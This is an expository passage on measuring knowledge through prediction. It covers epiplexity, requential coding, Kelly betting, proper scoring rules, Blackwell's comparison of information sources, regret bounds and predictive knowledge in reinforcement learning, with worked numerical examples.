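When the class of predictors is restricted, computation can create usable information. Let X be two fair coin tosses and let Y state whether they match. A predictor that can use only one symbol of X can't predict Y better than chance, so the usable information is zero. If a program compares the tosses and adds the result to X as a third symbol, the same predictor can use that symbol to predict Y perfectly, and the usable information is one bit. Shannon's mutual information is one bit both before and after, because an observer with unlimited computing power could have compared the tosses without the program. Similarly, the textbook contains more usable chemistry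 than the raw data, although it adds no observations.

Finzi and colleagues object that the restriction limits how long a predictor takes to run, but not how long it takes to find. A predictor that would take centuries to train still counts if it runs fast afterwards. The code lengths also measure only what remains unpredictable, not how much structure the predictor had to contain.

### Epiplexity

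Finzi and colleagues therefore return to the two-part code and add a time limit. They show that adding a time limit directly to sophistication makes it useless. In Koppel's version, a string's description consists of a program p and an input d, and sophistication is the length of the shortest suitable p. The program must halt on every input, which rules out a universal interpreter, a very short p that would leave all the structure in d. With a time limit, an interpreter with a timer always halts, so it is allowed as p. It works for every string, so every string has the same tiny sophistication.

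Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", avoids this because the model has to be a probability forecast. Let X be a random dataset, and consider every program P that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and draw samples, within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over datasets. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X). The average code length that remains is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). If 60 bits is the best program length for the example stream, its epiplexity is 60 bits and its time-bounded entropy over 3,000 symbols is 2,000.

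Averaging also prevents a program that stores a copy of the data from being the best program. Storing one particular series of 2,000 tosses makes a program 2,000 bits longer and no better at predicting any other series. Averaging requires a source that could have produced different data, whereas the structure function works on a single string.

The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. A generator might turn 256 bits into a million. The string's Shannon entropy is only 256 bits, but an observer without the seed gains nothing from knowing that. If the generator turns k bits into n and a fast test can distinguish its output from randomness with an advantage of at most ε, then

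n − 2 − nε < H_T(X) ≤ n + c and S_T(X) ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and T can be any polynomial. The output thus counts as almost pure noise, with practically no structure.

Proving that something has high epiplexity is harder. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that there are random variables whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. That logarithm is only about 40 for a trillion bits, so claims that real data contain a lot of structure rest on estimates.

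### Estimating it with neural networks

Nobody can search through all programs, so the estimates use neural networks. Counting the bits in a trained network's parameters would greatly overstate what it has learned, especially if a large network was trained on little data. Finzi and colleagues instead measure the training process in two ways.

The first is the length of a sequential code for the training data minus the code length for the same data under the finished network. On a graph of code length per symbol, this is the area between the training curve and its final level. Suppose a network starts at 3 bits per symbol, improves steadily to 2 over the first million symbols, and then stops improving. The area is a triangle of half a million bits, however long training continues. The area is small for random data, because the curve never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls almost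 at once.

This estimate isn't rigorous because both code lengths are upper bounds, so their difference can be too high or too low. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of that length would run within the time limit.

The second method, requential coding, gives an actual code for a network. A "student" network generates candidate texts from its own forecasts, using random numbers that the sender and receiver share. A "teacher" network, usually trained on real data, selects one candidate, and the student trains on it. The sender transmits only the index of the selected candidate. The receiver can generate the same candidates and rebuild the student without the teacher or the real data.

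Each selection takes about as many bits as the student's forecast would waste, on average, when encoding text from the teacher. If the teacher gives the next bit a 90 percent chance of being 1 and the student gives it 50 percent, the selection takes about 0.53 bits. If their forecasts agree, it takes close to zero bits, even when the next bit is a coin toss, so the code doesn't have to include the noise in the data.

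The time limit covers both training and encoding, at about six operations per parameter for each training token and two per parameter for each token the trained network encodes. Finzi and colleagues try many network sizes and amounts of training, and keep the combination that gives the shortest two-part code. Prequential coding usually gives estimates several times larger than requential coding does, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long.

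### Structure from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested their measure on a simpler relative of Conway's Game of Life, in which a rule updates each cell in a row based on that cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so the entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity close to zero. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high.

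In a second experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. With little compute, direct prediction gave the shorter two-part code. Its epiplexity initially rose with more compute, probably because the networks were learning how larger patterns move and collide. Beyond a certain amount of compute, writing out the intermediate rows gave the shorter code and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because those networks had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

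This makes epiplexity an awkward measure of knowledge, because the observer who has discovered the underlying law scores lower than the one with a long list of rules of thumb. Measuring bits saved would reverse the ranking. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops in epiplexity to be uncommon for natural data at realistic amounts of computing.

A predictor may also need more structure than the process that generated the data. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer, but a reader has to work out the name from the clues. To imitate this, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five starting cells from the networks. The networks eventually reached the best possible result, one bit of uncertainty for each hidden cell. Each additional hidden cell raised the epiplexity, and the computation the networks needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden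 cells.

### Chess, text and images

The main test of transfer to new tasks uses records of chess games. One group of networks trained on the moves followed by the final position, and another trained on the final position followed by the moves. Both orders contain the same information, but working out the moves from the position is harder than the reverse. The position-first order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity.

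Finzi and colleagues then trained a network of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first network was clearly better at sorting positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues explain that this network had built a richer representation of the board. However, the second task's examples also began with a position, and only the position-first network had practised predicting from one, so the familiar format may account for part of the advantage.

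In a comparison of natural data, with 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grey images, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99 percent of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels.

Published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls with more parameters and data, allow estimates for much larger datasets. If the part of the loss due to limited data is (D₀/D)^β after D training tokens, the estimated epiplexity of n tokens approaches

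S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · n^(1−β)

as computing grows without limit. The constants for text are β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion. For a trillion tokens the formula gives about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, which is 3 percent of the total information. For images of 32 by 32 pixels it gives about 5 billion bits, or less than 0.2 percent. Dividing images into learned pieces instead of pixels raises the figure to about 14 billion bits per trillion tokens, so the result depends on the alphabet as well as the subject.

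These numbers come from the less rigorous method, in which slow improvement counts as more structure. That is reasonable if the data are rich, but a poor training method would also slow improvement.

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues trained language models of 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens, favouring the kinds of text on which the model was improving fastest. These models did better than models trained with ordinary sampling on a set of seven tasks and on two other text collections. Finzi and colleagues calculated that the selected data also had higher epiplexity. Together with the chess results, this suggests a connection between epiplexity and transfer, but the comparisons are few, and Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity guarantees nothing about any particular task.

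### Follow-up work

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, examined the second method more closely in *Requential Coding*. They compressed networks of 100 million parameters trained on text and images. Their code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than a sequential code that includes the data. On 5 billion tokens of each kind, they again found the most structure in text, less in images, and very little in random or endlessly repeating strings.

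They also found that larger networks need fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, despite having up to a hundred times as many parameters. This helps compression, but it means that the estimated amount of structure depends on the learner as well as the data.

The new code does not fully separate structure from stored data either. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing as the networks began to memorise them. When they compared datasets, they avoided this by showing each token only once. The code also never gets shorter, even if a network later forgets something it learned. So it may overstate what the finished network now contains, which is what Flint asked about.

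*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a signal after each batch of data that takes little compute and could directly steer a network's training. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets, where a risk model can learn a great deal from a simulator of financial crises even though the simulator is a fixed program. The epiplexity of the simulated prices can fall sharply if the learner also receives the simulator's code, because how much structure there is to learn depends on what the learner already has.

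### Structure nobody needs

Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity measures structure regardless of whether it is relevant to a given task. They regard this as useful for choosing training data when the later tasks are unknown, but it is a serious gap in a measure of practical knowledge. The patterns of rule 54 have plenty of learnable structure, but few people will ever have to predict them. By contrast, knowing a single number, such as the depth of a harbour entrance, can save a ship.

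Flint raised the same point in the exchange about chemistry. Someone in a laboratory can easily measure how much a certain flask weighs or how far it stands from another, but usually nobody cares. A chemist wants to know which series of reactions will produce a particular molecule. Flint asked the reader how one might define the usefulness or generality of a question. A limit on effort doesn't settle that, since weighing a flask takes hardly any effort.

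## When better prediction is worth something to a decision-maker

For at least one kind of decision-maker, the number of bits a program saves exactly measures its practical usefulness. Practical usefulness here means how much better an agent does by its own goals when it can act on the program's predictions. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler whose private wire carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets at the old odds. Information theory had explained what a wire's transmission rate means only when people encode their messages, and Kelly wanted an explanation for cases without encoding.

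If the teams are evenly matched and the wire never errs, the gambler can bet everything on each game and double the money every time. Suppose instead that one message in ten is wrong. Betting everything still gives the highest average capital, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. After 100 games, the chance of not being broke is about one in 38,000. Kelly's gambler therefore bets only a fraction f of the capital. Each win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so over many games the number of doublings per game approaches

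0.9 log2(1 + f) + 0.1 log2(1 − f)

The growth rate of the gambler's capital is largest when he bets a fraction f = 0.8 of it on each game, which gives 0.53 doublings per game. The wire also transmits 0.53 bits per game, because the result of a game between equal teams carries 1 bit and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the wire's message. Kelly points out that a gambler who bets this fraction will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of anyone who always bets a different fraction, and stay ahead.

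The equality holds for any forecasting program. A gambler who divides all their capital in proportion to the program's forecast, as in Dawid and Vovk's account, doubles it once for every bit the program saves over the bookmaker's forecast. The bookmaker's forecast doesn't have to be accurate. Kelly shows that the gambler should ignore the posted odds when dividing the capital, and that the wire adds its full transmission rate to the growth rate whatever the odds are.

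Small differences in prediction compound when a gambler cares about long-run growth, can reinvest all winnings and can split the stake in any proportion. The bookmaker must also keep no share, and the bets must not affect the odds or the results. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated a gambler who receives two forecasts based on independent evidence. The correct way to combine the forecasts was to multiply their odds. Averaging the forecasts instead lost 0.089 bits per round, which over 100 rounds would leave the gambler with about 1/478 of the money that multiplying would have produced.

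Kelly also gives a case where the equality fails. A gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so his best policy is to bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a bookmaker offers even odds, and one program puts the probability of heads at 60 percent while another puts it at 99 percent. The gambler would bet on heads with either program and win 20 cents a week on average. If he could reinvest, and divided his money between heads and tails according to the program's probabilities, he would gain an average of 0.03 doublings per toss with the first program and lose 1.67 with the second.

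### A decision with one threshold

Like the weekly dollar, most everyday decisions are a choice between a few fixed options. Suppose protecting some goods from rain costs 20, and rain does 100 worth of damage to unprotected goods. Leaving them unprotected costs, on average, 100 times the chance of rain, so protecting them is cheaper when that chance exceeds 0.2.

Suppose it rains. A better program that raised the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 would have saved 0.85 bits, but the owner would have protected the goods at either forecast. A program that raised it from 0.19 to 0.21 would have saved only 0.14 bits, but the owner would have paid 20 for protection instead of losing 100, a net gain of 80.

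That gain exists only on rainy days. On a dry day, the same small change makes the owner spend 20 for nothing. Averages over many days give a fairer comparison:

| Change in forecast | True chance of rain | Bits saved per day | Money saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.9 to 0.19 | 0.3 | 1.44 | −10 |

The last row shows the most serious problem for measuring knowledge by prediction. A forecast of 0.19 is much closer to the true 0.3 than a forecast of 0.9 is, and it saves a lot of bits. But it falls below the threshold for protecting the goods, so the owner stops protecting them and the average cost rises from 20 to 30.

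### Bits as an average over decisions

Code length is one of many proper scores. A score is proper if forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting their actual probabilities. Another proper score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is an average over decisions like the one about rain, each with its own threshold. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

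To see how this works, compare the owner with someone who knows tomorrow's weather. Unnecessary protection wastes 20. Failing to protect wastes 80, since the other person would also have paid 20. Dividing by 100 gives a waste of c for a needless precaution and 1 − c for a missing one, where c = 0.2 is the threshold. If it rains after a forecast of q, everyone whose threshold is above q has failed to protect. Giving threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) and adding up the waste over all these thresholds gives

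∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from q to 1 of dc/c = −ln q

which is the code length of "rain", in units of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. If it stays dry, the people with thresholds below q have wasted c each, and the same calculation gives −ln(1 − q). So changing the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 on a rainy day saves 0.85 bits because it corrects the decisions of everyone with a threshold between those numbers. The owner, with a threshold of 0.2, isn't one of them.

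The same calculation gives the Brier score if every threshold has a weight of 2. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows the derivation step by step.

Leonard Savage had found an essentially equivalent description in 1971, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) presents alongside Schervish's. It starts from a curve showing, for each chance of rain p, the smallest average waste possible without knowing the weather in advance. For the owner of the goods, this is 80p up to the threshold and 20(1 − p) above it, two straight lines that meet at p = 0.2. Averaging many such curves, with corners at different thresholds, produces a smooth curve. If each threshold c has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the result is the entropy curve, which gives the average code length when the forecast equals the true chance. Savage showed that any curve that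 bends downwards in this way defines a proper score.

Tammet and colleagues checked Schervish's result by using their simulated forecasts to decide whether to send a possibly faulty answer for human review. When a review cost half as much as the loss it could prevent, averaging the two forecasts led to the same decisions as multiplying their odds. When a review cost a fifth as much, averaging raised the avoidable cost from 0.165 to 0.182 per answer. The extra cost, weighted and summed over all thresholds, was 0.0891 bits, the same as the loss in the betting game.

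### Whose decisions the average represents

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, assumes that beliefs have value only through the decisions they lead to, and uses Schervish's theorem to explain why one proper score can be better than another for a given person. The better score gives more weight to the decision thresholds that the person expects to face more often, or where mistakes would do more harm. Philosophers who hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good have trouble explaining why one proper score should be better than another.

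The Brier score suits someone who will be offered a two-dollar ticket on the event at a random price between zero and two dollars. Code length suits someone whose important decisions have thresholds close to 0 or 1, because it gives those thresholds more weight. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 6 at 0.2 and about 1,000 at 0.001. Small probabilities matter in Levinstein's example of fire insurance, where a homeowner who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a fire next year will pay far more for a policy than one who thinks the chance is 0.01 percent. Code length is an imperfect fit even here, because it makes no practical difference whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million, yet if the house burns down, the code length is 3.3 bits longer under the lower forecast.

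For rain, Levinstein recommends a score that gives more weight to the middle of the probability range, since decisions about umbrellas and picnics rarely depend on whether the chance is 5 percent or 4. The weights should also differ between propositions, because people are much more likely to act on a belief about rain than on one about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

A plain count of bits treats every symbol in the stream alike and gives the most weight to decisions with probability thresholds near 0 and 1. This suits Kelly's gambler, who bets on every symbol and loses everything if a symbol he gave probability 0 occurs. Few other people face such decisions. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) proves that every proper score comes from some decision problem, but the problem its proof uses is choosing a forecast when the loss is the score itself. The proof doesn't show that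 anyone faces that problem outside a forecasting contest.

Popular scores can contain strange assumptions of this kind. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of medical tests, is the chance that a test ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes work by David Hand showing that, for a test with accurate probabilities, this measure is also an average over decisions, but it weights the harms of different errors in a way doctors would have no reason to choose.

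### Sources that bits cannot rank

Levinstein gives an example in which two proper scores disagree about which evidence to collect. Alice thinks her baseball team has a 50 percent chance of winning tonight. She can find out who is pitching, which will change her estimate to 75 or 25 percent with equal probability. Or she can ask for a tip that has a 20 percent chance of revealing the result and otherwise gives her no information. The tip is better by the log score, saving 0.20 bits on average against 0.19 for the pitcher's name, but the pitcher's name is better by the Brier score.

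Suppose Alice can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the team wins. At a price of 50 cents, she makes 12.5 cents on average if she knows the pitcher's name and 5 cents if she has the tip. At 80 cents, the pitcher's name is useless because it never makes her more than 75 percent confident of a win, but the tip still earns her 2 cents on average. Alice does better with the pitcher's name at prices between about 31 and 69 cents, and with the tip at all other prices.

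In the early 1950s, David Blackwell found the exact condition for avoiding such disagreements. One source of information is at least as good as a second for every decision-maker if and only if the second is a garbled version of the first. Garbling means scrambling the signal by a rule that may involve chance but doesn't depend on the true state of the world. The clear signal can't be worse than the garbled one, because anyone who has it could scramble it and then act exactly as the owner of the garbled signal would. It is harder to prove the converse, that if no scrambling of the first source reproduces the second, then the second is strictly better for some decision-maker.

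In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice trusts two friends completely. Carol will say that the chance of a win is either 80 or 20 percent, and Bob will say either 60 or 40. If Alice swapped Carol's answer for the opposite one at random one time in three, the resulting reports would be exactly as reliable as Bob's, so Carol is the better source whatever Alice plans to do. Similarly, a well-run poll of 5,000 voters is always better than one of 50.

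But neither of Alice's two sources of information about the game is a garbled version of the other. The tip sometimes makes her certain of the winner, which no scrambling of the pitcher's name could do. And she would guess the winner correctly only 60 percent of the time with the tip, against 75 percent with the pitcher's name. Garbling can't increase the number of bits saved, so that number always agrees with Blackwell's ranking where there is one. Like any other single number, it also ranks or ties all other pairs of sources, and some decision-makers would be right to choose differently.

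### Free evidence

A weaker claim holds for every decision-maker: free evidence never lowers the utility they expect. I. J. Good showed this in 1967, as Levinstein mentions. The action that looked best before seeing the evidence is still available afterward, so choosing the best action for each possible finding is at least as good in expectation as sticking to the original plan.

The proof assumes that gathering the evidence takes no money, time or other resources, and that it does not change the options or outcomes, as it might if a competitor noticed. It also assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility, expects to update correctly on the findings, and is free to ignore them. The theorem is about expectations, so evidence can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case, as when a report of clear skies leads someone to leave the goods uncovered and it rains.

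An economist's view of information makes the theorem almost obvious. In a comment on Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, John Wentworth suggests imagining that agents choose an action for every possible state of the world. Lacking information constrains that choice, as a limited budget would, because an agent must act the same way in any two states it can't tell apart. Wentworth's example is a medieval smith who would like to treat iron differently depending on its composition. Giving the smith a piece of paper whose symbols vary with the composition removes the constraint, which can't lower the best result available.

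Better prediction may not improve a decision-maker's results. Suppose a smith works with two equally common kinds of iron, and a paper tells him which kind he has. The right treatment gives a plough worth 10, the wrong one gives a plough worth 4, and a compromise gives a plough worth 8 with either kind. Without the paper, the smith's best choice is the compromise, since guessing gives ploughs worth 7 on average. With the paper, he can always choose the right treatment, so the paper is worth 2 per plough. If the compromise gave ploughs worth 10, the paper would be worth nothing, although it would still provide a full bit of information about the iron.

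### A guarantee that runs one way

Good's theorem relies on the decision-maker's own expectations, which may be wrong. There is also a guarantee in terms of what actually happens, and it shows that sufficiently good prediction is useful for every goal. Let P be the true distribution of the next symbol and Q the program's forecast. The total variation distance δ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and write U_P(a) for the average utility of action a under P. Replacing P by Q changes the average utility of any action by at most δ. Let a be the best action under P, and let b be the best under Q, which the decision-maker actually takes. Then

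U_P(a) ≤ U_Q(a) + δ ≤ U_Q(b) + δ ≤ U_P(b) + 2δ

where the middle step holds because b is the best action under Q. So the regret, meaning the utility lost by relying on the forecast instead of the true probabilities, is at most 2δ.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects δ to code length. If coding with the forecast takes D more nats per symbol on average than coding with the true probabilities (a nat is about 1.44 bits), then δ is at most √(D/2), so the regret is at most √(2D).

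This limit is nearly exact in some cases. Suppose a coin lands heads 55 percent of the time, the program forecasts 50, and somebody wins a prize worth 1 for guessing correctly. The forecast gives no reason to prefer heads, but someone who guesses tails wins 45 percent of the time instead of 55, a regret of 0.1. The forecast wastes only 0.007 bits per toss, and the formula gives a limit of 0.1001. Tiny errors in prediction can therefore lead to substantial regret, and halving the limit requires cutting the waste to a quarter.

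The guarantee becomes strong over a long stream. If a 60-bit program in a mixture describes the stream's true distribution, the mixture's expected total waste is at most about 60 bits. For someone who makes a separate decision about each symbol, this limits the average regret per symbol to 0.17 over 3,000 symbols and 0.005 over three million. This limit holds whatever the person's goals are, which partly answers Leong's doubt about finding a good goal-independent definition of knowledge.

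The guarantee doesn't imply that poor predictions lead to poor decisions. The owner of the goods can act perfectly well on a forecast of 0.5 when the true chance of rain is 0.9. Better prediction reduces the largest possible loss, but it doesn't always reduce the actual loss. The guarantee also depends on how many bits a program still wastes, which can't be calculated from the bits it has saved. If a program has saved half a bit per symbol out of two, the remaining one and a half could be noise or patterns it has missed.

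Calibration removes some of the danger. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, and the same holds for every other percentage. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, explain that someone who maximises average utility and sees only a calibrated forecast can't do better than to act as if it were true. They could also ignore the forecast, so following it is never worse on average than having no program. The 19 percent forecast that caused the owner's losses wasn't calibrated, because it rained on 30 percent of those days.

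### When the action changes the stream

The derivation of the regret limit uses the same P for every action, which is reasonable for rain, since carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Levinstein makes the same assumption and gives an example of a case it excludes, in which your chance of getting a promotion depends on whether you bribe your boss.

Suppose a warehouse has had a guard every night for ten years, with almost no burglaries. A program gives each night a 0.1 percent chance of a burglary, which lets it encode the record in close to the fewest bits possible. The owner sees the low number and dismisses the guard. The forecast was right about nights with a guard, but the owner needed to know what would happen without one, and the data included no such nights.

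When actions affect outcomes, each action a has its own true distribution P_a and needs its own forecast Q_a. The regret is at most the total variation distance between P_a and Q_a for the action taken, plus the same distance for the best action. The stream contains only the consequences of actions people take, so it can't test the forecasts for other actions. A program could therefore predict the stream perfectly and still recommend terrible decisions for as long as people followed it. To fix this, someone has to try other actions, or the program needs knowledge of causes that its score on this stream doesn't measure.

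The forecast can change the stream too. If a bank's customers all read a forecast that the bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Levinstein excludes such cases by assuming that beliefs don't affect the events they are about.

### Acting on a set of possibilities

A program that outputs a set of possible symbols gives no probabilities, so a decision-maker cannot calculate an average loss. The decision-maker can still choose the action whose worst result within the set is best. Given {rain, dry}, the owner of the goods would pay 20 to protect them rather than risk losing 100. Given {dry}, the owner would leave them uncovered. This rule is cautious. If the true chance of rain is 10 percent, an owner given {rain, dry} spends 20 to avoid an average loss of 10.

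Kiyani and colleagues show that this caution is right for a decision-maker who chooses a tolerated risk, such as 10 percent, and wants the highest utility that the outcome will reach with at least 90 percent probability. If the decision-maker knows only that the sets contain the true outcome at least 90 percent of the time, the worst-case rule gives the best guarantee across all situations consistent with that knowledge. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that such a person does as well with a set as with the full probabilities, provided the set is designed for that person's utilities.

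The best set for this purpose is not necessarily the one that predicts best. Suppose tomorrow will be dry with a probability of 84 percent, stormy with 7 percent, or bring hail with 9 percent. A farmer can cover the crop or leave it:

| Action | Dry | Storm | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the crop | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Cover the crop | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The set {dry, hail} leaves out the least likely outcome and has a hit rate of 93 percent. The worst case for an uncovered crop is then 0, so the farmer covers the crop and can count on 50. The set {dry, storm} has a hit rate of 91 percent, which is still high enough, and the worst case for an uncovered crop is 60. The farmer therefore leaves the crop uncovered and gets at least 60 with a probability of 91 percent. Yet {dry, hail} saves 0.29 bits and {dry, storm} only 0.24, if each program gives the missing outcome a probability equal to its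 actual error rate.

Kiyani and colleagues give a general method that computes, for each action, the utility level the action reaches with the required probability. The agent chooses the action with the highest level, and the set contains every outcome for which that action reaches it. Their full method also varies the required probability from case to case, so that the agent takes more risk where that gains the most, while the overall hit rate stays at its target. Constructing the sets requires the agent's utilities, so two agents who face the same stream may need different sets.

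### Better predictions or more appointments

Even when better prediction helps, another change may help more. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied this for employment offices that want to find the people most at risk of long-term unemployment and support them early. An office can improve its predictions or interview more people. They measured success by the share of those most at risk whom the office interviews.

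A machine-learning model used German administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015 to predict how long each newly registered person would stay unemployed. On later data, it explained 15 percent of the variance (an R² of 0.15), which is typical for predictions about people's lives. If the lengths followed a bell curve, that would save only about 0.12 bits per person.

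In Germany, unemployment counts as long-term after a year, and about 15 percent of the cases lasted that long. Interviewing the 10 percent of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would have reached 28 percent of those who became long-term unemployed, and interviewing the top 25 percent would have reached 56 percent. With perfect predictions, an office could reach all of them by interviewing 15 percent of jobseekers. With the actual model, it would have to interview about 40 percent to reach three quarters of them.

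Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared interviewing another 10 percent of jobseekers with raising R² by 0.1. Starting from the actual model, the additional interviews reached more of the people at risk than better prediction did over a wide range of capacities. For an office that picked people at random, better prediction was worth more once the office could interview at least 10 percent of jobseekers. In their theoretical analysis, which assumes bell curves, small improvements in prediction matter most when R² is close to zero, or when it is close to one and the office has roughly as many appointments as there are people at risk.

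They also tried a decision tree that uses the answers to at most four questions about each person and fits on a sheet of paper. Its R² was 5 percent lower than the complex model's, and it reached 1 to 8 percent fewer of the people at risk, depending on the number of interviews. An office might reasonably prefer the tree and spend the savings on staff.

The comparison doesn't include costs. If ten more percentage points of capacity cost five times as much as the better model and reach only twice as many additional people, the model is the better investment. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated better predictions by shrinking all errors by the same proportion, but a real improvement might mainly reduce errors for the people most at risk. They also assume that an unnecessary interview does no harm. They count a success once the office has identified a person, so the results don't show whether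 the support that follows shortens anyone's unemployment.

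## Tests on learning agents and language models

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error what actions bring reward, want to express everything an agent knows as predictions about its own stream of sensations and actions. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, proposes the boldest version, in which all knowledge is private and reduces to such predictions. On this view, "My keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel keys. *ELK Thought Dump* objected to theories of this kind because agents with different sensors would have private languages. Ring accepts that knowledge is private and argues that statements about a shared world have meaning only as far as they reduce to predictions about someone's own stream.

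### Predictions built on predictions

The basic unit of this programme is the general value function, or GVF. It answers questions of the form "if I behave this way, how much of that signal will I get?" A designer has to choose the signal C, the policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions), and a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes later amounts count for less. The correct answer at time t is the average, under that policy, of

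C_{t+1} + γC_{t+2} + γ²C_{t+3} + …

Suppose the signal is 1 when the agent bumps into a wall and 0 otherwise, the policy is to walk straight ahead, and γ is 0.9. The GVF's value is 0.9², or 0.81, if the wall is three steps away, and 0.39 if it is ten steps away. When the signal is reward, a GVF is the ordinary value function that many reinforcement-learning agents estimate.

The agent can learn these answers without waiting for the bump by using temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves its old estimate towards the signal it just received plus γ times its new estimate. If γ is 0.9, and the agent estimated 0.6 at three steps from the wall and 0.9 at two steps, with a signal of 0 in between, it raises the first estimate towards 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This method needs only the agent's own stream and no human labels.

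Ring's version has a stopping condition instead of a discount, and can add a final value when the behaviour ends. To predict the number of steps to the nearest wall, the signal is 1 for each step forward and the behaviour stops at the wall. To predict whether a basketball shot will succeed, the signal is 0 and the final value is 1 if the ball goes through the net, so the correct answer is the probability of scoring. Ring prefers such questions to predictions of the next observation, because people rarely need to know what will happen exactly one moment from now. For example, a driver pulling out onto a road wants to know the chance of a crash, whenever it might happen. That chance could be calculated from a perfect forecaster of the next symbol, but only by adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible continuations.

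GVFs can also predict the outputs of other GVFs. The first ones predict what a sensor will register right after a simple action. Later ones predict the values of earlier predictions, and the agent can learn new behaviours that maximise or minimise a prediction. In a thought experiment, Ring builds twelve layers this way. The lowest layer consists of pixels, touch and force sensors and a few actions, and the highest layers correspond roughly to doorways, walls, rooms and floor plans.

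Ring picked every prediction in the thought experiment by hand and leaves open how an agent could decide which predictions are worth making. This is a large gap because an agent could make unlimited predictions. Ring considers usefulness perhaps the most important quality of knowledge for an agent with goals, but the definition of a GVF does not ensure that its answer is useful.

### When a prediction counts as knowledge

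*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) applies the traditional conditions of truth and justification to the predictions of GVFs. A GVF's prediction is true to the extent that it matches the amount of signal that actually follows. Justification is harder to assess. If justification means reliability, someone has to choose a longer period or a set of situations over which to measure it, because a program that outputs random numbers can be exactly right at one moment. A robot cannot feasibly test every possible situation, and Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world favours one selection over another.

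They compare this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver passes through an area full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but whether the driver is reliable at recognising barns depends on whether one counts just this barn, this area or the whole country.

Their own example uses data from a person operating a robotic arm. Two GVFs predict the angle of the elbow motor over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. They share a signal, policy, discount and learning method, but receive different input features. One prediction rises and falls before the angle does, while the other only follows it. Yet the second has the smaller absolute error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. Engineers use such predictions to control artificial limbs, where a signal that arrives after the movement has begun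 is of little help.

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, construct a simpler case in which a signal switches between 0 and 1. One predictor's output rises before each pulse and falls before the pulse ends. The other predictor, which they call a tracker, outputs the signal's previous value and again has the lower error. If the pulse were a collision, the tracker's output would rise only after the collision had happened.

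For example, suppose the signal repeats a cycle of ten steps at 0 and ten steps at 1, and both predictors forecast only the next value. The tracker is wrong at the two switches in each cycle and right otherwise. The other predictor anticipates every switch but is always off by 0.15.

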